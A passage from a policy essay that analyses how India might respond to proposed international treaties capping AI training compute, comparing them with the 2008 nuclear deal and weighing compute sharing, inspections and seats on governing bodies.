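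Stockpiling chips would not help a country much, since each generation soon falls behind the next. Belfield calls this crucial to the plan, because members could keep pressuring a country that had already bought many chips.

Belfield's inspections would be lighter than those under the 10^24 ban. They would start with published documents and remote checks that show whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. Inspectors would later visit only the largest data centres, where they might check just a random sample of chips for tampering. India would probably find this easier to accept, especially if its inspectors had the same access abroad.

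Belfield admits that critics could say his chip agreement creates "an unfair divide", as they have said of the NPT. Any country could formally qualify by meeting the standard, but the countries that make the chips are all American allies or partners, and he thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs. If that project went ahead without India, India could comply with every rule and still be outside the group that built the best models.

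*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would leave a network of national AI safety institutes to set and revise a compute threshold. The institutes would examine models above the threshold during training, with access to their inner workings, and governments would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers and report how much compute each one used, so Jio, Tata and Yotta would have new duties even if they never trained a model.

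India cannot calculate how much this treaty would restrict its developers until it knows the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. An Indian developer would reach the lowest threshold with about 700 GPU-hours, but would need the entire GPU pool for a week to reach the highest. Influence over the threshold would therefore matter more to India than influence over any other term in the treaty.

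India has its own safety institute, which could help. Institutes may be able to make the most sensitive checks only on models from their own country, in which case they would have to accept each other's results. India's institute might then do most of the examining of Indian models, and India has shown that it objects less to approval requirements when it grants the approvals itself. But Belfield does not list the institute among the founding members of the international network.

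The conditional treaty would ideally cover government and military models too. It applies the same duties to everyone, even an international research laboratory. India might still object more strongly to limits on military models than to an unequal civilian treaty, because it has a record of protecting the weapons programmes it values.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed inspecting countries more than companies. An International AI Organisation would certify governments whose regulation met its standards, much as aviation bodies check national regulators. Trager's group suggested requiring companies to have a licence to train models above 10^24 FLOP, and cloud companies could refuse to serve anyone without one. To stay certified, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification.

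The 10^24 threshold is much easier for India to accept here than in the ban. Sarvam might need a licence for its next model, but an Indian regulator would issue it. Foreign inspectors would mainly judge whether that regulator did its job, and the same standard would apply to every country. The trade clause would still give India a strong reason to comply, because its large IT companies sell AI services to business clients. The weakness is certification itself, because a failing grade could do serious economic damage. India would therefore want a say in who awarded the grades.

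### An Indian cap of 10^28

Waslekar's proposal is the only one of the five that starts from India's interests. He wants India to rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement" with a universal training cap of 10^28 FLOP. The cap would initially last ten years and be reviewed every five years. The agreement would also create a shared research laboratory and regional training centres.

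He calls it an inverse NPT because it would restrict a few very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese, and leave other countries room to catch up. Unlike the NPT, it has no cut-off date and no privileged class. India would lose nothing at present, because a run of 10^28 FLOP would take about seven billion GPU-hours. Even at the subsidised price, that would cost 450 billion rupees, more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

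The cap would not restrict the leading companies immediately either. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cap is 500 times higher. He cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. If growth between those two figures were steady, the largest runs would pass the 10^28 cap around 2028. The leading companies would then have to stop scaling while India continued. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, would have preserved the nuclear powers' lead.

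Waslekar calls for expert validation and rigorous audits but does not say who would inspect what. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need to monitor only the largest data centres, none of which is likely to be Indian for now. He would also limit inference, the running of a finished model, to 10^21 FLOP, but does not say whether this applies to one task, one day or the model's lifetime. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could process about five billion tokens within that limit, which is more than enough for one task but far too little for a model with millions of users.

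This proposal is private, and there is no sign that the government has adopted it. But Waslekar has readers in the foreign policy establishment. NatStrat, an Indian security research centre, also published the essay, and NatStrat's convenor, Ambassador Pankaj Saran, wrote the foreword to the 2026 report by Waslekar and colleagues. Saran argued that India could legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI countries because it supplies them with customers, talent and data.

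| Design | What India could no longer do | Inspection India would accept | Same rule for all states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement (2025) | Train new models above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^22 without US and Chinese approval | Every cluster above 16 H100s | Same caps, but two states hold vetoes |
| "IAEA for AI" and "NPT for AI" (2024) | Import many advanced chips without approved regulation | Remote checks, later visits to the largest sites | Same standard, but chip-making states control supply |
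| Conditional treaty (2025) | Continue a run that safety institutes judge too risky | Access to models, audits and site visits | Yes, ideally including military models |
| Certification of states (2023) | Let companies train above 10^24 without a licence | Mainly of India's own regulator | Yes, if certification is fair |
| Universal cap (2025) | Nothing at present | Audits, with details still open | Yes |

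### Why a high cap gets more expensive

India's largest training run may have been around 10^24 FLOP. If Indian runs now grow fourfold each year, roughly the pace of the projection Belfield cites, India would reach a cap of 10^26 in a little over three years and one of 10^28 in six to seven. If Waslekar's ten-year cap took effect in 2027, it would start to restrict India in about 2033, before the first term ended.

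That assumes the cap stays fixed, which would make it less useful for safety as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, in ten years a developer could match a 10^28 FLOP run using today's algorithms with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to what Waslekar's ratio implies Indian models were using in 2025. Almost anyone could then build what the cap was meant to prevent while staying under it.

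Progress can also come in jumps. One study that Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Thresholds also become outdated as better hardware lets more developers reach them. When Trager's group suggested a threshold of 10^24 in 2023, India had no public pool of chips. An Indian company with 4,000 good chips could now pass that level in a week.

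To keep up with steady threefold progress, a cap would have to fall by about two-thirds each year. India would meet it on its way up:

| Starting cap | India reaches it if the cap stays fixed | India reaches it if the cap falls by two-thirds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | After 3.3 years | After 1.9 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | After 6.6 years | After 3.7 years |

Even if Indian training runs grew more slowly, doubling each year, a falling cap of 10^26 would bind them after about two and a half years. These dates are illustrative because they depend on a rough starting figure and an assumed growth rate.

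A falling cap would also be less equal than a fixed one. The United States and China could train very large models before the cap fell and keep them unless the treaty required their withdrawal, while India would never be allowed a training run of the same size. Better algorithms would narrow the gap in ability, but the United States and China could use them too.

India should therefore care as much about who can change a threshold as about its initial value. Under the superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, and the American and Chinese council members would decide whether to keep the change after 30 days. The conditional treaty leaves revisions to the safety institutes. Waslekar's five-year reviews would give India more warning, but if progress is threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor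 of about 240 between reviews.

A cap could become politically harder for India to accept even before any Indian developer reaches it. Officials told Business Standard in November that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models altogether, and that it had asked the defence sector to look for uses for models from the IndiaAI Mission. Defence organisations are already developing language models that run on isolated networks. India has mostly refused treaties that restrict its core security programmes. If its armed forces come to depend on Indian models, it could view a cap that looks harmless today as one of those restrictions.

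## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

In 2008 India accepted permanent inspections in return for trade and kept control of its weapons programme. It may not accept limits on AI on similar terms, because its position in AI differs in several ways from its nuclear position in 2005, when the negotiations began.

### What India has to bargain with

In 2005 India already had nuclear weapons, and nobody could realistically make it give them up. Other governments could leave its whole programme outside the non-proliferation system or bring part of it inside, so even a partial deal gained them something. By contrast, India has no frontier model today, and its signature on an AI treaty would not stop any frontier training now under way.

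Some Indian commentators think the country's market could give it similar bargaining power. Yadav calls India the largest market for AI users and developers after the United States and China (*The fable lesson*, 2026). He cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. American companies depend on foreign users. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that over three-quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms were abroad (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

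India has less power as a market than its number of users suggests. Its share of world output is under 5% at market exchange rates. That is a better guide to what its customers can pay than its share of global economic growth, which Ajay Kumar puts at nearly 17% in his Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026). Heavy use also makes a boycott painful, because Indian workers would lose tools they use daily. The threat of losing Indian customers might persuade an American company to lobby for access, but governments write treaties, and the threat gives them much less reason to change the terms.

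India would also struggle to use its engineers as leverage. The Tribune's *India's AI ambition faces structural limits* puts the technology services workforce at about 5.8 million, but notes that AI is reshaping demand for the industry's entry-level coding and testing. The leading laboratories employ only thousands of people. Many Indian engineers already work in Silicon Valley, and the government can't make them return.

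India is a useful but replaceable place to build data centres. Sunil Gupta, head of the data-centre company Yotta, told Business Today that India imports 20,000–25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion. That is about 0.3% of the nearly $700 billion that Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Gupta also estimated that India would need 6–9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity within five to seven years, while Belfield projects that a single frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030.

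The Tribune concludes that India lacks "structural leverage" over compute, standards and binding rules. That is right for a treaty with a high cap on training compute, which could work without India for years. But India would have leverage over a treaty with a low cap. If it stayed out of a treaty that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, its developers could exceed the cap with chips they already have, and an embargo on new chips would take years to shrink that stock.

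India's signature therefore matters most for the strictest treaty, which would also require India to give up the most. It will matter more as India installs more chips. The 95,000 GPUs that Yotta plans could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month, even if each were only as fast as an H100. This gives India a reason to build capacity before it negotiates, and gives a treaty's sponsors a reason to approach India early.

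### Who controls the supply

India still depends on imports. It was short of uranium in 2005, and it now gets its advanced chips and the most capable models from abroad. But far fewer companies and governments control the supply of AI than of nuclear goods. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that the NSG covers, while many of the steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies each.

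The 2008 waiver was hard to win because it needed the consent of all 45 NSG members, but the group could not restore its ban without another consensus. American export controls on AI can change much faster. In early 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put India in a second tier of buyers. A KPMG partner told Business Today that this meant an effective limit of about 50,000 advanced GPUs for the whole country. India would have reached that limit in a little over two years at its recent rate of imports. The rule would also have barred large cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their AI capacity in any one second-tier country.

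President Trump withdrew the rule before it could restrict anyone. India gave up nothing in return, whereas the NSG's 1992 ban lasted 16 years and ended only after India had accepted inspections. Business Today reported that by February 2026 India faced no export restrictions on advanced AI chips. In a joint trade statement, India and the United States also promised to increase trade in GPUs. An analyst described this as a sign of stable policy, "not a legally binding commitment".

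India faces no chip embargo, so a treaty cannot offer to lift one. The treaty's sponsors would have to threaten an embargo, as they would under Belfield's chip agreement, or offer India something better than ordinary trade. Access to the most advanced models is closer to the nuclear case, since India spent months negotiating for access to Mythos.

Openly released Chinese models have no nuclear equivalent, because no supplier can take back a model once India has downloaded it. President Xi promoted open-source AI at the BRICS summit in September, though Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes India as preferring a path between Washington and Beijing. Open Chinese models make access to American AI less valuable as an incentive for India to accept limits. But a treaty that included China would probably restrict new releases, leaving India with only the ageing models it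 had already downloaded.

Pax Silica currently has no rules comparable to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but it could still develop into an AI suppliers' group. India is already a member of Pax Silica, whereas in 2008 it was seeking a waiver from the NSG, which it did not belong to. If Pax Silica adopted common export rules, India could help write them and might not need a waiver.

### Could India separate civil from military compute?

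Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods and measure plutonium, which made it practical to inspect some Indian reactors and not others. Chips are much less specialised, so the same GPUs can train a crop-advice model one day and a military targeting model the next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was "blurring", according to Xinhua.

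Some separation is possible. Indian defence organisations are already developing language models for isolated networks, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Nobody seems to have published a separation plan for Indian data centres, but one modelled on the 2006 nuclear plan would need at least these parts:

1. India would register its large clusters, label each one civil or strategic, and record the serial numbers of the chips.
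2. Inspectors would check that chips did not move from civil sites to strategic ones.
3. Cloud companies would identify their customers, so that the armed forces could not rent civil chips unnoticed.
4. India would promise not to use models trained at civil sites for military purposes.
5. The parties would agree on where the strategic sites could get their chips.

In the 123 Agreement, India promised not to use American nuclear material, or anything produced with it, for weapons. A similar promise about AI models would be very hard to check. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is missing, but a model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place. The remote checks that Belfield describes would send coded challenges to random chips, and a late answer might reveal an undeclared training run. But these checks show only that a chip is busy, so they can't distinguish military from civil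 work.

India would find it just as difficult to supply its strategic sites. In 2008 it agreed that its unsafeguarded reactors would get no imported fuel, which it could accept because it mined enough uranium for its weapons. It has no comparable domestic source of AI chips, so a rule that reserved imported chips for civil sites would leave its armed forces with the chips they already had.

A treaty on frontier AI might not need this division, because a very powerful model could be dangerous whoever trained it. The amount of computing an exempt site could do matters more. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so an exempt site would need about 80 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP within a year and about 8,000 to reach 10^26. Under the 10^26 cap, India could therefore have a substantial military computing centre closed to inspectors, as long as the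 treaty limited the total number of chips at such sites.

That limit would go further than the nuclear deal, which placed no ceiling on India's military reactors or warheads. Other governments could tolerate this because India already had nuclear weapons and the deal was not meant to remove them. A cap on AI training, however, loses its purpose if a signatory can exceed it in an exempt data center.

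### Rules that nobody has written yet

India needed the 2008 waiver because the NPT had divided countries into fixed classes 40 years earlier. No treaty has yet done this for AI, so India could try to prevent such a division instead of seeking an exemption later.

Governments are still arguing about where to discuss AI governance. On 25 November a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the subject by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft backs the UN as a forum for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and addresses support for the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. The United States and the EU objected. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules, much as India has.

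Kumar argues in Business Standard that India should use this opening. He proposes Indian regulations that would set stricter testing and oversight requirements for AI above certain capability thresholds, and compares them to the rules for handling nuclear material. He also wants India to organise cooperation on technical verification among countries other than the United States and China, and to press those two towards principles that everyone accepts.

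Helping to draft the limits would make India more likely to accept them, but India also helped negotiate the NPT and the nuclear test ban and then refused to join either. Time may also be short. Belfield expects institutions for AI to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did, while Kumar thinks the danger could arrive within this decade. If he is right, a few governments might write the rules in a hurry after an accident, and India could again have to respond to a finished text.

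If India helps draft the limits, the Montreal Protocol is a better precedent than the nuclear deal. In London in 1990, India negotiated rules that gave every developing country money, time and technology, so it did not need special treatment or a sponsor to persuade each of the other members.

### The missing American sponsor

President George W. Bush spent three years getting the nuclear deal through Congress and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Many commentators believed he did so partly to balance China. The US government still wants India as a partner in competing with China, but it opposes treaties that would limit frontier AI.

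Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He instead offered American exports, with government financing for developing countries, technical volunteers, and a programme to bring foreign companies into the American supply chain. He too drew a lesson from nuclear history, saying that nuclear power could have been a foundation for abundance but the world left it "abandoned" for decades, and that he did not want fear to lead to the same outcome for AI.

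In June Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said it was time to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the UN or in China's new AI organisation (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He said more than 20 countries supported an American initiative for light regulation. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Washington also opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons (IBTimes UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, 2026), so India, which has called a treaty on those weapons premature, faces no American pressure to change its position.

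American policy also weakens any bargain that other countries might offer. In 2005 the United States could not sell India reactors until India accepted inspections. It now offers India chips and data centres without asking for any limit on AI. India has little reason to accept a restriction in return for goods it can already buy, unless it starts to doubt that the sales will continue.

The strongest reason to expect a change is that American policy on India has reversed before. The United States imposed sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests, and seven years later Bush proposed the deal. The current administration will also control frontier AI when it sees a threat, as it did in its June order to Anthropic. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios's speech also treated regulatory frameworks as necessary, though he meant national ones. A new president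 will take office in January 2029.

Even then, India might not get a sponsor like Bush. China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If Washington changed course, it would probably have to agree on limits with Beijing first. The United States would then have less reason to build up India's AI against China's, and more reason to stop India from becoming a gap in the agreement. It might press India to sign instead of persuading other countries to make allowances for India.

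### Homi Bhabha's conference and the mistakes that followed

Other Indian writers draw on nuclear history without looking for exceptions. In *The Bhabha Blueprint*, a reprint of his 17 February newspaper column, Raja Mohan (2026) writes about 1955, when Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's atomic programme, presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. Bhabha argued there that developing countries should have access to advanced technology. He was also building India's programme with help from the United States, Canada, Britain and France.

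Raja Mohan, a foreign policy analyst, thinks Bhabha understood that only countries with their own capacity can shape international rules. But in Raja Mohan's account, India misread the politics of nuclear technology after Bhabha and Prime Minister Nehru died in the mid-1960s, and was isolated by the mid-1970s. Its domestic programme stagnated, while China and South Korea, which started on civil nuclear power much later, built industries that export reactors.

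Vision IAS's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026) summarises the column for civil service candidates. On AI, he advises India to build up its computing power and skills, deepen its partnerships, especially with the United States, and contribute to debates on governance from practical experience. In an earlier column, summarised in Civilsdaily's *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*, he warned against exceptionalism. In what seems to be the end of that column, in The Indian Express, he blames India's "political posturing" over technology in the 1970s for setting the country back. He also calls for a larger role for private companies, because they lead AI research in the West, whereas governments led nuclear development.

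This history leaves out that the Canadian help from Bhabha's partnerships included the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. That test, as well as any diplomatic misjudgement, led to India's isolation. A supplier that remembers the test would want strict guarantees before sharing frontier AI with India, however cooperative the Indian government seemed.

Raja Mohan's advice is still close to current policy. On 3 December, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar said that AI made national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). A government following this approach would probably not rush to accept a cap, since it expects others to take it more seriously once it has built more capability.

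### How the differences change the prediction

The premises matter to different parts of the prediction. If India has less to bargain with, for example, it may have to settle for less, but that wouldn't show what it wants.

| Premise from the nuclear deal | In AI | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| India depends on foreign supply | Holds | India is still likely to want protection against a cut-off |
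| Others gain from India's signature | Holds in part: a low cap needs India, a high one doesn't yet | India can ask for most from the strictest treaty, and for more as it adds chips |
| India needs a group of suppliers to lift an embargo | Fails for chips, holds in part for the most advanced models | Ordinary trade is a weak incentive; sponsors must threaten denial or offer more |
| India can open civil sites and keep military ones closed | Holds in part, if the cap is high and closed sites are small | India would have to limit its military compute, which has no parallel in 2008 |
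| Other countries have already written the rules | Fails | India can seek good terms for a whole class of countries, as it did in 1990, and may need no exception |
| An American president will work for India's terms | Fails for now | A copy of the 2008 deal is unlikely before US policy changes, and India can buy American AI without accepting limits |

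## Shared compute, a seat or an exemption

India can already buy American chips and models without limiting its own AI, so a treaty's sponsors would have to offer something it can't buy. They could offer a share of pooled computing power, a place in the body that makes the rules, or an exemption from some of those rules. Nobody has formally offered India any of these.

### When joining is worth it

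India gains by joining a treaty if:

access + status + lower risk − forgone development − inspection > value of staying outside

All the terms are measured against India's position today. Access means the compute, models or money that India gets for signing. Forgone development is the value of the models it would otherwise have built. The cost of inspection includes delay and lost secrecy as well as money.

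Lower risk gives India a reason to sign only to the extent that the reduction depends on its signature. If the United States and China would stop training larger models anyway, India gets that safety without joining. Risk is therefore a weak reason for India to join a treaty with a high cap, which can work for now without India, and a better reason to join one with a low cap.

Sponsors could bring India in by offering it more or by making refusal more harmful, for example by having members stop selling chips to countries that don't join. Threats can backfire, though. The clause that made India's ratification necessary for the nuclear test ban treaty to take effect hardened India's opposition to it.

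The condition helps identify which part of India's decision each offer would change. It can't predict what India will do, because no government can measure status, secrecy and money in a common unit.

### How a small chance of a cut-off reverses the decision

If Indian companies stopped training large models, their engineers would move to other work and their chips would age. If a foreign supplier withdrew access to its models a few years later, India would have neither foreign models nor its own. Even the threat of withdrawal could force India to make further concessions.

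In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. They write that if the leading AI states suddenly withdrew benefits that other countries had planned on, those countries could be more vulnerable and dependent than before. A related research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is what recourse other countries would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements.

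An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose India's officials score a treaty as follows:

| Term | Points (invented) |
|---|---|
| Access | +80 |
| Status | +10 |
| Lower risk | +20 |
| Forgone development | −50 |
| Inspection | −10 |
| **Total for joining** | **50** |
| **Value of staying outside** | **40** |

India should join, by a margin of 10 points. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier cuts India off. India would lose the 80 points of access and another 70 from the disruption to banks and ministries that had come to rely on the models. The expected loss is 10% of 150, or 15 points, which reduces the value of joining to 35 points, so India should stay out. Any chance of a cut-off above about 7% would reverse the decision.

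If the treaty instead guaranteed a year's notice and let India keep a working copy of the latest model, India might lose only 50 points in a cut-off. At the same 10% chance, the expected loss would be 5 points, and joining would be worth 45. Those two clauses would be worth more to India than an extra 9 points of access.

### Three ways to share compute

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing into three types: sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money made from AI. Proposals for compute fall mostly under the first two. Governments could create regional pools of chips, run a joint facility, or grant conditional access to models.

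The newest proposal, from the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, is for shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's report gives no size, cost or operator, and the proposal doesn't require restraint in return. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the risk framework under discussion there that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The pools are therefore closer to aid than to a bargain, though a later treaty could include them.

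Pools of this kind would help countries that have far less compute than India. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. Shikoh Gitau, who runs an African AI company, said at a session of the New Delhi summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has about 5% of that (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). India's public pool of 38,000 GPUs could supply all 2.5 million GPU-hours in under three days.

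India would therefore be more useful as a host than as a recipient. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested that India's national supercomputers could form the core of a shared hub, which would give partner countries compute credits and train their officials. At the New Delhi summit, a working group chaired by India, Kenya and Egypt proposed MAITRI, a voluntary, non-binding platform for sharing compute, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who presented it, said most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access.

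Sharing compute faces practical obstacles. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance told the same session that delays of 50–100 milliseconds made it impractical to share compute between India and Indonesia. That seems too pessimistic for training, since a researcher who submits a job and waits days for the result won't notice a tenth of a second. Laws that require data to stay inside a country are probably a bigger problem. India also already has GPUs to spare, and Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public-interest AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because nobody nearby has suitable data or models.

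A joint facility would work more like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Some treaty proposals go further and give such a laboratory a monopoly on training large models. Scholefield and colleagues describe two of these. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a similar body with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Indian companies would lose the right to train large models, but Indian scientists could work at the frontier if India belonged to the laboratory.

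The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) has a different plan for pooling. It argues that countries other than the United States and China could combine their compute and probably build their own frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would probably take much more investment. If India took part, this could give it an alternative to both powers. But the project would also add another frontier developer, which a treaty with a low cap is meant to prevent.

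Conditional model access is the simplest to set up. A company lets approved users access its model over the internet, and their governments accept certain safety rules in return. Dennis and colleagues compare this to "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s American programme that offered civil nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Suppliers who remembered India's 1974 nuclear test would want to know early if AI were being diverted to forbidden uses.

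### What $3 billion would buy

After the New Delhi summit, The Tribune reported an estimate that about $3 billion could give developing countries meaningful access to compute. It did not name a source, but the figure matches the target that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set at the summit for a Global Fund on AI. According to the speech published by the United Nations, he wanted the fund to pay for "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems", so compute would get only part of the $3 billion. Guterres called the sum less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, as UN Geneva (2026) reported. That comparison does not show how he arrived at the figure, and there seems to be no published costing.

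Even if the fund spent everything on chips and nothing on buildings or electricity, it could buy about 96,000 Nvidia H100s at 2025 prices. That is about as many GPUs as Yotta plans to install in Delhi. If the fund divided its money by population, India would get roughly a fifth, or $600 million, a little over half the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The money would be welcome, but India has shown that it can raise that much itself.

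The fund is also small next to the cost of frontier models. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, and at that price three runs would use it up.

They also suggest reasons why benefit sharing might not be worthwhile, some of which apply especially well to India. Ordinary markets may spread AI without help. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9% of India's monthly GDP per person, but prices were falling so fast that subsidising today's models could soon be pointless. Compute is also of little use without skilled people, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Rich countries also have a poor record of keeping promises of this kind. In 2023, only five of 31 exceeded the UN's long-standing target for foreign aid.

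India mostly doesn't need an offer of cheap GPUs, but it can't easily buy reliable access to the best models. A guarantee that those models will stay available would respond to what its officials requested after the June 2026 cut-off.

### Who holds the off switch

At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that governments should have a "kill switch" for foreign AI models they buy, so that a small country could stop a dangerous model on its own territory. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica. India might want that too, but its main complaint in June was that somebody else could stop a model it wanted to keep using. A treaty could give India this kind of switch without addressing that complaint.

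The form of sharing largely determines who can end it:

| What India receives | Who can stop it | What India keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | The developer or its government | Nothing |
| Cloud computing credits | The cloud company or its government | Its own data and models, if it has copies |
| Time on a regional pool abroad | The host country or the pool's managers | The same |
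| A share in a joint laboratory | The governing body or the host country | Whatever the rules let members take home |
| Chips in India | India, unless the chips have remote locks | Working chips, but no replacements |
| A downloaded model | Nobody | The model, which ages |

Suppliers worry most about the forms of shared compute that India could rely on most. Dennis and colleagues count a provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed as an advantage of cloud computing. The provider can also check whether customers are training a forbidden model. Suppliers have no such control over chips in India, and every chip delivered there would make it easier for India to exceed a cap if it later left the treaty.

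Special hardware might narrow this gap. Gomes wants chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing, so that countries could run open models on their own machines under supervision. India would keep control of its chips if they only reported violations, and other countries would still get a warning. It would lose that control if a foreign command could also shut the chips down. Dennis and colleagues caution that such mechanisms still need a lot of research.

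A legal solution may be available sooner. The treaty could let a supplier cut off access immediately only if a model was dangerous, and require an independent panel to confirm the danger within, say, 30 days. In any other dispute, the supplier would have to give long notice and keep the existing model running. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends clear eligibility rules and independent review for access to public compute, and the same principle could apply to withdrawing access. According to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Guterres wants developing countries to have locked-in access to AI. An American supplier might still obey Washington rather than the panel, so India would also want a copy of the model.

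If South Asia had a regional pool, most of the chips would probably be in India, and its smaller neighbours would have to trust the Indian government to keep them running. India would find it hard to refuse those neighbours the guarantees it demanded from the United States.

### Consultation, a vote and a veto

A seat in an AI body could give India very different amounts of power. A right to be consulted would require the other members to hear India before they decide. A vote would give India a direct say, but the other members could outvote it. A veto would let India block any decision by objecting.

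The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India only consultation in 2008. India did have a veto over the nuclear test ban in Geneva, but a veto is less useful if other countries can move the decision elsewhere, as they did with the test ban.

For AI, India would most want a say in lowering the cap as algorithms improve. The cap would soon be useless if every member could veto a change, but if India had only one vote among 35, the others could keep lowering the cap until it stopped Indian developers. The Montreal Protocol's rule is a compromise, since new cuts need a majority of developing countries as well as a majority of the rest. Under that rule, India couldn't block a lower cap alone but could with enough allies.

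Emergency decisions need a different rule, because a council that had to wait for two majorities might act too late against a dangerous model. The council could order a short halt on its own but would need both majorities to extend it.

A seat in an international body can be useful even if the body doesn't regulate anything. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes an international institution to collect data on who controls compute and who can use it. The G7 countries would help found it, but any country could join and help run it. The centre hopes the institution would prepare the way for a later organisation that managed access to compute. India would do better to join at the start, when members decide what to count, because the later organisation might use those statistics to decide who gets chips.

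No country, including India, has a seat on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, so an Indian scientist on it would not represent the government. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't set rules.

### The IAEA's reserved places

An international body can guarantee seats to technically advanced countries without naming them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does on its 35-member Board of Governors. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member country from that region. This usually produces 13 designated members, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22.

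India has been on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency since the agency began in 1957, even though it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's original statute treated South Asia as a region of its own, so India was sure of a seat while its nuclear programme was still small. It therefore sat on the Board that approved its own safeguards agreement in 2008.

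No country has a veto on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and a simple majority decides most questions, but a vote can still be valuable. In September 2005, two months after President Bush and Prime Minister Singh announced the nuclear deal, India voted with the United States for a resolution that found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The seat gave India a vote that Washington wanted, but it also exposed India to American pressure that it could have avoided without one.

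The same rule for AI would reserve places for the ten most advanced countries in AI and for the leading country in each region those ten left out. Whether India qualified would depend on the measure. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes cites. All other countries share the remaining tenth, so a country could get into the top ten with only about 1% of the total. India might manage that once Yotta's GPUs are running, unless its competitors grow faster. India would have a much stronger claim if the measure included users or engineers.

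The regional rule would be less reliable for India than it was in 1957, because the IAEA has since combined South Asia with the Middle East. If an AI body copied that region, India would compete with the United Arab Emirates, whose companies Dennis and colleagues list among those pursuing frontier AI. They list no Indian company. India would have good reason to ask for a separate South Asian region, since how the regions are drawn could decide whether it had a permanent seat.

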